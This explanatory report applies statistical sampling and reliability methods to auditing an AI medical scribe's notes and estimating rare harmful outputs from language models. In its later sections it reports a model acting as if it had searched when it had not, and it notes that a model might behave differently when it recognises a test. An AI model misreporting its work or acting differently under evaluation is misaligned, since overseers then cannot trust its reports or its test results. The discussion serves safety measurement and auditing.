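Reading more notes from the same 50 templates hardly helps. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 50/0.2 = 250 independent reviews.

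The formula is an approximation for clean samples, but a concrete case gives a similar answer. Suppose some templates are faulty and produce a wrong note one time in five, while the rest are perfect, which makes r about 0.2. Twenty notes from a faulty template will almost always include a wrong one, so 50 clean templates rule out a share of faulty templates above about 6%, and therefore an overall error rate above about 1.2% (one fifth of 6%).

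A hospital can't measure r from a sample with no errors, so it needs earlier lots in which reviewers found some. If the hospital draws 1,000 notes individually at random from the whole lot, the 0.3% bound holds for that lot however its errors cluster, because the lot is fixed and only the draw is random. The hospital needs to correct for clustering when reviewers pick templates first and then notes within them, or when it wants to predict how the scribe will do on templates the scribe hasn't used yet.

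### Dodge's continuous plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for production lines that never pause to form a lot. ASTM, a standards organisation, expects such plans to appeal mainly to semiconductor and pharmaceutical companies, whose lines run without clear breaks. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out Dodge's procedure:

1. Review every output until i in a row are right.
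2. Then review only a fraction f, chosen at random. As soon as a reviewer finds an error, return to step 1.

Reviewers correct every error they find. If the error rate is a constant p, a spell of full review lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) outputs on average, and a spell of sampling lasts 1/(fp). Combining the two gives the long-run share of outputs reviewed and the share passed on with an error:

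share reviewed = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

errors passed on = p × (1 − share reviewed)

With i = 100, f = 10% and an error rate of 1%, a spell of full review covers about 173 notes on average. The sampling spell after it covers an average of 1,000, of which reviewers read 100. They therefore read 273 of every 1,173 notes, or about 23%, and about 0.77% of all notes go out with an error.

| True error rate | Share of notes reviewed | Wrong notes passed on, as a share of all notes |
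|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.90% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The share of outgoing notes that are wrong peaks at about 1.1%, when 2.1% of notes are wrong before inspection. This peak is the average outgoing quality limit, and the hospital gets it without grouping notes into lots.

The guarantee requires a lot of labour. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later US military standard, allows continuous sampling only where enough people are available to inspect everything when required. The hospital network produces about 4,800 notes a day. At a 1% error rate, the plan would need about 1,100 reviews a day and would switch to full review about four times a day. Cutting f to 1% would reduce this to about 130 reviews a day, but 0.97% of notes would still go out with errors, so the plan would correct almost nothing and serve mainly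 as an alarm.

Constant switching was a problem in factories too. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a version that tolerates an isolated error and returns to full review only if a second error turns up within the next k inspected items. This version reacts slowly when quality drops sharply, so they added another that also checks the four items immediately after any error.

The 1.1% limit assumes a constant error rate. Lieberman's *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (1953) proved that Dodge's procedure still guarantees a limit without that assumption, though a higher one. Hryniewicz gives it as (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is 8.2% for the hospital's plan. The worst case is a producer who makes only perfect notes during full review and only wrong ones during sampling. Each cycle then contains 100 perfect notes followed by an average of ten wrong ones, and the reviewer catches only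 the last. The nine remaining errors are 8.2% of the 110 notes. One statistician attributed this pattern to an omniscient "evil demon", and critics consider the limit unrealistically harsh.

A sudden jump in the error rate is a more plausible threat. With f at 10%, each error has a 10% chance of being reviewed, so an average of nine errors get through before reviewers catch the first, whatever the new rate. If an update raises the scribe's error rate from 1% to 11%, reviewers catch the first error after an average of 91 notes, less than half an hour's output.

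That assumes physicians return their reviews instantly. If they take two days, another 9,500 notes will have gone out, about 1,000 of them wrong. For a busy scribe, this delay can matter far more than the choice of f.

### Switching rules and model updates

A hospital that does form weekly lots can let earlier results decide how strictly to judge the next one. The Department of Defense set these rules in 1989 and applied them to each severity class separately:

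| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejections within five consecutive lots or fewer |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive acceptances |
| Normal to reduced | Ten consecutive acceptances, few enough defects in those samples, and steady production |
| Reduced to normal | One rejection, or irregular production |
| Stop accepting lots by sample | Five rejections in total under tightened inspection |

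After the last of these, sampling resumes only once the producer has corrected the cause, and it resumes at the tightened level.

ISO says switching is meant to protect the consumer automatically when quality deteriorates and to offer cheaper inspection as an incentive to keep quality good. The 2026 edition of the standard adds to this incentive with a procedure for skipping inspection of some lots when both the producer and the product qualify.

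Switching rules help most when a lot is about as likely to pass as fail. Under the plan that accepts a lot with up to three errors in 132 reviews, if every lot has 3% errors, there is an 88% chance that at least two of the first five fail and trigger tightened inspection. If tightened inspection keeps the 132 reviews but allows only two errors, the chance of accepting a lot with 3% errors falls from 44% to 24%. A scribe whose error rate stays at 1% has only about a 2% chance of triggering tightened inspection in a given five weeks.

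The rules all use past lots as evidence about the next one, and a model update weakens that evidence. Neither military standard mentions AI, but *MIL-STD-1916* comes close to a rule for updates. It requires a return from continuous sampling to full inspection when the units no longer share one configuration, when production conditions become unstable, or when production stops for more than three operating days. ISO similarly requires inspectors to treat each production process separately.

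At the hospital, a new model version therefore starts its own record. If the old version had qualified for reduced inspection, the new one returns to normal inspection, or to full review under Dodge's plan. The record should also restart when the prompt is rewritten or the inputs change, such as when the first notes arrive from a paediatric clinic. If the vendor updates the model every two months, no version will qualify for reduced inspection, because qualifying takes ten weekly lots.

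Resets depend on knowing that something changed. If every note is labeled with the version of the model and prompt that produced it, the hospital can start a new lot where either one changed. When a vendor changes a hosted model without notice, the hospital can detect the change only from the error counts, which is a good reason to keep some random sampling even after a long run of clean lots.

### Looking at the results as they arrive

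A hospital with a live stream of verdicts will want to check it every day, but repeated checks raise the risk of a false conclusion, much as extending a sample after an error does. For large samples, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm if the hospital runs it on all the data so far after each of five equal batches, and about a 25% chance with twenty batches. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which someone who watches the result continuously and stops when it looks significant is certain to reach a false conclusion eventually.

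An e-process is a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often anyone looks at it. The easiest way to understand one is as a betting account. Suppose the vendor claims that at most 1% of notes are wrong, and a sceptical auditor bets against the claim, starting with one dollar. Each right note multiplies the account by 0.95/0.99, a loss of about 4%. Each wrong note multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or five. If exactly 1% of notes are wrong, the average multiplier is

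0.99 × (0.95/0.99) + 0.01 × 5 = 1

so the bet is fair, and if fewer are wrong, the auditor loses money on average. A result known as Ville's inequality then says that the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars while the vendor's claim is true. The auditor can look after every note, stop at any time, and reject the claim if the account reaches 20. Two wrong notes among the first seven are enough, as are three among the first 47. (Wald's sequential test tracks the logarithm of the same account.)

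This account responds slowly if the model gets worse after a long good record. After 300 correct notes, the initial dollar has shrunk to about four millionths of a dollar. If the error rate then rises to 5%, the account would take about 370 more notes to reach $20, based on its average growth, compared with about 75 for a new account. Splitting the initial dollar among many accounts that start at different times avoids most of this delay, though each account starts with less. Zhou and colleagues use such a split to allow for an auditor who needs time to learn where the errors are, and the same arithmetic applies to a model that deteriorates.

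Clusters remain a problem even with the freedom to stop early. The bet is fair only if, given everything already seen, each new note's chance of being wrong stays within the claimed limit. After one wrong note from a template, the next note from that template may be far more likely to be wrong, and counting both as fresh evidence will make the account grow too quickly.

### Auditors who choose where to look

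Most people who test an AI system find a weak spot and keep testing it, rather than sampling at random from everything the system does. A sample chosen by targeting weak spots cannot give the average error rate, so Zhou and colleagues asked what it can establish. They set up two opposed null hypotheses, which are claims that stand until the data contradict them.

The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, meaning the system meets a chosen accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share of cases. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's search strategy will settle on a failing subgroup within a fixed budget of observations. Each hypothesis has its own betting account. At every step, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it at random, and gets a verdict. If the first account reaches 20, the auditor has shown that a failure mode exists.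 If the second does, the system has passed this audit. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so the overall chance of a false conclusion stays at 5% without further correction.

An auditor can demonstrate a failure at any point, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget runs out, because continuing the strategy might still reveal a failure.

The method was tested on a language model that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing, drug use and family contacts, from clinical notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts in 88% of comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. Eleven categories fell short of the required 83% accuracy. An automated auditor, which was not given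 the category labels, learned from the text which cases were likely to fail and concentrated on the weak categories. The best of the four betting schemes also spread its stake over different starting times and adjusted its bets to the observed failure rate.

Each note supplied 28 of the 2,268 comparisons, so the comparisons are not fully independent. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1 within a note, the design effect would be 3.7, and the comparisons would provide as much information as about 613 independent ones.

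According to the abstract, the method can reach rigorous conclusions "sometimes with as few as 20 observations". The results section reports 15 to 25 observations for a simulated test on science questions, in which the auditor knew beforehand where the model failed. The figure of 20 also applies to finding failures, and passing a model can take more observations. The clinical test had a budget of 40, but a pass would have required at least 56 even if every extraction was correct, because each correct extraction could multiply the second account by at most 1/0.83.

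Whether a model passes depends heavily on the auditor. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed models with a built-in weakness in chemistry, because they seldom concentrated their samples there. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits, but warn against treating them as evidence of robustness. They prove that a pass implies robustness only if the auditor is strong enough to find a failing subgroup whenever one exists, and only in the limit of a large budget. A hospital would have to test separately whether its auditor is that strong, for example by planting known errors and checking whether the auditor finds them.

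Even a perfect auditor gives no assurance about subgroups below the chosen size, which was 5% of cases in these experiments. Suppose the scribe gets every note about one rare drug wrong, these notes make up 0.5% of the total, and it gets 95% of every other kind of note right. Any group that contains all the drug's notes and makes up 5% of the total is still 85.5% right, above the 83% threshold. The scribe should therefore pass under the audit's definition, even though a 100,000-note lot would contain 500 wrong notes about that drug.

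## Why rare severe errors escape a sample

If 500 of 100,000 notes are wrong, or one in 200, a random sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The errors that worry hospital staff most can be far rarer. Suppose the network's scribe has written one million notes, about seven months of output, and 20 of them, or one in 50,000, contain a severe error such as a dose ten times too high.

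### Twenty severe errors in a million notes

A sample of 3,000 notes covers 0.3% of this lot, so each severe error has a 99.7% chance of staying outside it. All 20 stay outside with a probability of about 0.997^20, or 94%. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, the network needs a sample size n for which

(1 − n/1,000,000)^20 = 0.05

and the answer is about 139,000. (The rule of three would give 150,000. Lot size makes some difference here because reviewers would be reading 14% of the lot.)

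| Notes reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one severe error | Severe errors found, on average | Severe errors left, on average | Upper bound if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.8% | 0.06 | 19.9 | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 46% | 0.6 | 19.4 | 98 |
| 139,000 | 95% | 2.8 | 17.2 | 20 |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Finding an error, bounding the error rate and removing the errors are separate tasks, and a sample can fail at any of them. With 3,000 reviews, the network will probably find no severe errors. It also can't bound the rate usefully, because a clean sample of that size is compatible with about 1,000 severe errors in the lot, fifty times the true number. Finding one by luck wouldn't improve the estimate, which would then be 333, with an upper bound of nearly 1,600.

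Removing the errors takes the most work. After 139,000 reviews, about 17 of the 20 errors are still in patients' files. To be 95% sure of finding all 20, physicians would have to read 99.7% of the notes. Finding one error helps with the others only if it reveals a cause they share. For example, if the scribe heard "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", the network can search the whole lot for that dose and correct every case.

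If physicians recognize only half of the severe errors they read, the number of reviews needed doubles from 139,000 to 278,000. Reviewers also tend to be less vigilant when errors are rare.

### A zero acceptance number does not help much

A hospital might respond by accepting a lot only if the sample contains no severe errors. The acceptance number, here zero, limits only the errors in the sample, so an accepted lot can still contain severe errors. With 3,000 reviews, this plan accepts the million notes 94% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a plan that tolerates one severe error. Only a larger sample would substantially lower the 94% acceptance rate.

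If the scribe kept making severe errors at the same rate, an average of about 16 such lots would pass before one failed. At the network's pace, this would take more than nine years and let through over 300 severe errors. A vendor is unlikely to keep one version of a model for nine years, so most of the evidence would be about versions no longer in use.

The rule has some value because it commits the hospital to act on any severe error it finds. It would stop 95% of lots with 1,000 severe errors, but it would rarely stop a lot with only 20.

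### When a few errors carry most of the harm

A hospital might care less about the number of errors than about the total harm they cause. Total harm is harder to estimate than an error rate if most of it comes from a few outputs.

Suppose 2% of the million notes contain a minor error that costs $50 to fix, and each of the 20 severe errors costs $1 million. The minor errors cost $1 million in total and the severe ones $20 million, so the average loss is $21 per note. A sample of 3,000 notes will contain about 60 minor errors. In 94% of such samples there is no severe error, and the estimated average loss is about $1 per note. If the sample contains one severe error, the estimate rises to about $334.

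The estimate is correct on average over all possible samples, but no individual sample gives an answer near $21. If a sample contains no severe error, its estimate is about 20 times too low, and the usual margin of error gives the hospital false confidence in it. The 95% interval is roughly $0.75 to $1.25 because it is calculated from the variation within the sample, which includes none of the costly cases.

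Adding reviews improves the estimate slowly. Even with 139,000 reviews, the standard error of the estimated total is about $11 million, more than half the true total. Accountants can give large invoices a higher chance of selection because the amount is printed on them, but notes don't come with a record of the harm they might do.

### The limit in reliability engineering

Aircraft engineers faced this arithmetic when they began using computers for flight controls. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They asked how anyone could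 show that a system met the requirement.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA, calculated what testing would take. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and the system handles K inputs an hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

A failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy of the system until it fails once would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would be too little evidence to judge the system reliably.

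Engineers had hoped to do better by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

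Littlewood and Strigini explained why software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first and get fixed first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In a command and control system they examined, when the 40th failure occurred, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was about 70 times. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

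Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. The only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure. So if the network rewrites the scribe's prompt to correct the cause of a severe error, the scribe's record of clean reviews starts again.

One error in 50,000 is far from one in a billion hours, and a computer could easily generate 150,000 test notes. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that fast tests of a slow system can work. For a system that receives one input a month and tests that take a tenth of a second each, they put the testing time at 16 days. But they added that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. For clinical notes, judging the answer is nearly all of the work. At ten minutes a note, 139,000 reviews would occupy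 one physician full time for about 13 years.

No expert is needed to detect a fatal crash by a driverless car, but the miles needed to measure the rate of such crashes take a long time to drive. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet must cover about 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no worse. Strictly, its software would have to stay the same throughout.

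People draw different conclusions from these limits. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but also recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. These positions are compatible, since testing can support modest claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, thought that the levels anyone could justify scientifically were "relatively modest".

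### Prior evidence, proxies and redesign

If the sample is too small to support the claim alone, the network can add other evidence. Suppose it wants to conclude from 3,000 clean reviews that severe errors affect at most 20 notes in a million. A Bayesian could reach that conclusion, but only with a prior worth about 147,000 clean reviews. (This uses an exponential prior, which adds imaginary clean reviews to the real ones.) The sample would lower the upper bound only from 20.4 per million to 20.0, so nearly all of the assurance would come from what the network believed beforehand.

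Such a prior may be justified if it rests on many earlier lots from the same version of the scribe, but not if it rests on the vendor's reputation. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining evidence from testing, design and good engineering practice would raise the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not enough to solve the problem.

A second option is to measure something more common that accompanies severe errors. Suppose 1% of notes contain a medication error, and one medication error in 500 is severe. A sample of 3,000 notes will contain about 30 medication errors, which puts their rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 14 to 28 severe errors in the million notes. This estimate depends on the ratio of one in 500, for which the sample provides no evidence. If an update halves the ordinary medication errors but doesn't change the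 number of severe ones, the same calculation will give an estimate of about ten severe errors when there are still 20.

The third option is to make a single error matter less. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, recommends designing life-critical systems so that their reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure. The hospital could let the scribe draft medication orders but require a pharmacist to check each one against the patient's record before it is sent. If the pharmacist catches 95% of the severe errors, one of the 20 gets through on average. The hospital can measure the pharmacist's catch rate by planting errors instead of waiting for real ones.

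The benefit is less certain if the second check is another AI model. Multiplying the two models' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. Two models that make the same error transcribing an accent would produce the same wrong dose. Butler and Finelli examined the independence assumption for aircraft that run several separately written programs and compare the results. They argued that experiments could not establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it were too weak to justify assuming it.

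Redesign seems the strongest of these replies because it reduces the harm even if the network's estimate of the error rate is wrong, though it doesn't help the network measure that rate.

### Making the rare event common

Statisticians have a way to estimate rare probabilities without waiting for rare events, called *importance sampling*. They sample from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and give each result a weight that corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability that the model being tested produces output x, q(x) is the probability that a substitute model produces it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, then

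probability of harm = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x), over outputs drawn from the substitute

Suppose a model answers a certain question harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, and a deliberately unsafe copy does so half the time. A harmful output is then typically 5,000 times more likely to come from the copy, so it gets a weight of 0.0002. If 250 of 500 outputs from the copy are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. Asking the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful output.

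Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They started with 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, asked plainly, without jailbreak tricks. For each request they took one "greedy" output, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word or word fragment, and then 10,000 random outputs. An AI judge decided which outputs were harmful.

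| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% figure for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples, not the share of its answers that were harmful. A request with a true probability of one in 10,000 of producing a harmful output has a 63% chance of being counted.

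The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000, at random, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful output even if the model never produced one. Olmo's result of 17.9% suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate on that model is at most about one in 50,000, if false alarms are spread evenly, but the rate could differ for other models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes.

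To build the unsafe copy, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the average difference while the model wrote. Adding too much of this difference produces text that the original would almost never write, which gets a weight near zero and contributes little to the estimate. They therefore mixed the copy's word choices with the original's, or let the copy write only the opening words before the original took over. They chose the best combination of settings on 10% of the requests and used it for all of them.

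With 1,000 outputs per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary outputs, and Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their experiments. But the comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary outputs contained nothing harmful, leaving about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to check with any practical amount of ordinary sampling.

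Small changes in wording also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to evade safeguards. With Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated probability of harm of about one in a million, but for one rewording the estimate was 19%. An accurate estimate for one request may therefore poorly predict what happens when users ask for the same thing in their own words.

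Other researchers change the inputs instead of the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which benchmark questions a model is likely to get wrong, samples those questions more often, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The paper reports relative standard errors of about 1% for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. At a rate of 0.01%, ordinary sampling would need about 100 million answers to reach that precision.

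Any such method has to find the failures first. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs on small models, where they could measure the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method had 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling did best, but Wu and Hilton point out that it will probably return no positive estimate when an example of the behaviour is hard to find. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which needs no example, did better than ordinary sampling.

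### Working without access to the model

Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a hospital that rents a scribe from a vendor doesn't have them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method called RareTrap that needs only prompts and responses.

RareTrap generates 1,000 random prompts and scores each response for severity. It keeps the worst 10%, makes small changes to their prompts to produce 900 more responses at least that severe, and repeats from the new set. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. When Eshra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort for responses of 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments) or more, the severity threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the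 responses in the last set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability, from 3,700 evaluations, was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.

The method needs a severity score that rises gradually towards the event. Response length and repetition, the only two behaviours tested, each provide such a score, and a program can measure both. It is much less clear what score would rise gradually towards the omission of a drug allergy, and physicians would have to assign that score thousands of times.

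The prompts are also artificial. RareTrap builds strings of 40 tokens from a vocabulary supplied by a small language model, and changing that model can greatly change the estimate. The estimated probability that Nemotron-Nano-9B would produce an overlong response was 55% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say the results should be treated as controlled comparisons, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Repeated runs agreed well with ordinary sampling in four settings, but Eshra and colleagues don't claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

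### Forecasting from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the worst of tens of thousands of queries from a few hundred. A query that has never produced a harmful output still has some probability of doing so, which the paper calls its *elicitation probability*. The largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and the method extrapolates that growth.

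Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the largest probability, −ln(p), tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln(p) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 4.1 for the worst query in 100,000, which is a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test set.

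They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, forecasts were that close 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

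Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that counted any response containing a key word, and the forecasts remained accurate. All the tests assumed that future queries would come from the same source as the test queries, but real users change what they ask, and some deliberately adapt to the model's defences.

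Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) came closest to testing real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and used AI graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was how often it would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

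Before checking GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% (30 per million) or more, and their audit found none. The hospital's 20 severe errors per million would fall below that threshold. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would be unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it, which would be importance sampling applied to real traffic.

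### From the model to the delivered notes

These methods estimate how often a particular model produces an event, as defined by a program or an AI judge, on a particular set of queries. They don't give the hospital an upper bound on severe errors in its million notes. To apply these estimates to its notes, the hospital would need evidence that the judge agrees with physicians about severe errors, including errors of omission. It would also need to test the same version of the scribe on queries that match the visits behind its notes. Even then, a model that can recognize a test might behave differently during it.

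Even with perfect estimates, the network wouldn't know exactly how many severe errors are in the notes already written or which notes contain them, because the estimates describe what the scribe would do if it wrote the notes again. Suppose the network knew the exact probability of a severe error for every visit, and these probabilities added up to 20. The existing notes could easily contain anywhere from 12 to 29 severe errors.

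Physicians could, however, use the estimates to choose which notes to read. Suppose 15 of the 20 severe errors are in the 10,000 notes with the highest risk scores. Physicians who read those notes carefully could find and correct all 15. The other 990,000 notes would contain the remaining five, and a random sample of 3,000 of them would miss all five 98.5% of the time. A sample with no severe errors would still be compatible with nearly 1,000 severe errors in those notes, almost the same bound as before, even though physicians had corrected three quarters of the severe errors.

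## Weighting the sample by value, as accountants do

Every invoice shows how much money is at stake, so financial auditors can use that amount to decide which records to check. This is harder for physicians, because someone must estimate the risk in their notes before they can read the riskiest ones first.

The international standard is ISA 530. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British text, most recently as *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). Auditors of US listed companies follow *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors of most other US companies follow AU-C 530, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to O'Reilly's *AU 350*, AU-C 530 made no significant change to the earlier US rules when it took effect in 2012. All three standards let auditors choose between statistical sampling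 and professional judgement.

### What the auditor is trying to limit

Auditors call the consumer's risk in acceptance sampling the *risk of incorrect acceptance*. It is the chance that a sample leads them to accept a ledger that is materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. They call the producer's risk the *risk of incorrect rejection*. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection as a matter of efficiency, since further checks would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion.

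Both belong to *sampling risk*, which shrinks as the sample grows. *Non-sampling risk* covers every other way of reaching a wrong conclusion, such as misreading a document or choosing a test that can't reveal the error, and would remain even if the auditor read every record. The AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017) explains that a representative sample gives results like those the auditor would get by examining every item in the same way. So if physicians overlook a certain kind of error in the sample, reviewing a larger sample, or the whole lot, won't help them find it.

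The PCAOB holds that planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible. This is a strong assumption for clinical notes, where two competent reviewers may disagree about what counts as an error. An amended version of the PCAOB's paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026.

The auditor tests against the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total error in an account that the auditor is willing to leave undetected. According to the FRC text, this limit must allow for many small errors that add up to a material one. The PCAOB suggests examining every item in which an error could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement, and sampling only the rest.

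### Drawing dollars instead of invoices

Suppose an AI system reads invoices totaling $50 million and enters them in a company's ledger, and the tolerable misstatement is $500,000. In *monetary unit sampling*, the auditor treats the ledger as 50 million separate dollars, draws dollars at random, and checks the whole invoice that contains each one. A $100,000 invoice is therefore 100 times as likely to be drawn as a $1,000 one.

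If $500,000 of the ledger should not be there, a randomly drawn dollar has a 1% chance of being one of the wrong ones. The calculation is therefore the same as for a lot in which 1% of notes are wrong:

selections = 3.0 × $50,000,000 / $500,000 = 300

The factor of 3.0 is the rule of three again, a rounded value of −ln(0.05).

Most wrong invoices are only partly wrong. Auditors call the overstated share of an invoice its *taint*, so an invoice entered at $10,000 that should be $6,000 has a taint of 40%. If each invoice has recorded value b and taint t, the total overstatement is the sum of b × t over all invoices. When taints are below 100%, $500,000 of overstatement must be spread across more than $500,000 worth of invoices, so the sample is even more likely to include an overstated one. A clean sample of 300 therefore rules out $500,000 of overstatement, however the errors are distributed.

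The auditor can divide $50 million by 300 to get a sampling interval of $166,667, pick a random starting point in the first interval, and take every 166,667th dollar from there. This method can't miss an invoice at least as large as the interval.

Suppose half the money is in 100 invoices of $250,000 each and the other half is in 9,900 small ones. Two of the large invoices are entirely false, enough to reach the tolerable misstatement. If the auditor drew 300 invoices, each equally likely to be chosen, the sample would miss both false ones 94% of the time. Monetary unit sampling always includes both. It also takes less reading, because many of the 300 sampled dollars fall in the same large invoices, leaving only about 250 separate invoices to check.

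### One invoice that is 40% too high

Now suppose that 299 selections are right and one, a $10,000 invoice, has a taint of 40%. The dollar drawn from that invoice represents an interval of $166,667, so the auditor projects an overstatement of 0.40 × $166,667, or $66,667, for the ledger.

The upper limit is much higher. If the invoice had been entirely false, the 95% factor would have risen from 3.0 to 4.75, the value for one error. The usual method, called the Stringer bound, adds only 40% of that increase:

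upper limit = $166,667 × (3.0 + 0.40 × 1.75) = $616,667

The limit of about $617,000 exceeds the tolerable misstatement of $500,000, so the audit fails. The original $500,000 already equaled the tolerable misstatement, and the error adds its projected $66,667 plus $50,000 for sampling risk.

The size of an invoice smaller than the interval doesn't affect the projected error. An invoice for $100,000 with the same taint would also add $116,667, because it represents fewer other invoices. For an invoice larger than the interval, the auditor counts the actual error and projects nothing, since the method selects every such invoice.

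The ledger fails even though its estimated error is only 13% of the tolerance, because the plan left no room for any error. If the ledger contained $100,000 of overstatement, all in invoices with a taint of 40%, the auditor would have a 78% chance of drawing at least one of those invoices and failing the ledger. A plan with 370 selections would have passed the ledger despite the same single error, since 3.70 × $50,000,000 / 370 is exactly the $500,000 tolerance. This is why auditors are supposed to consider the expected errors before choosing a sample size.

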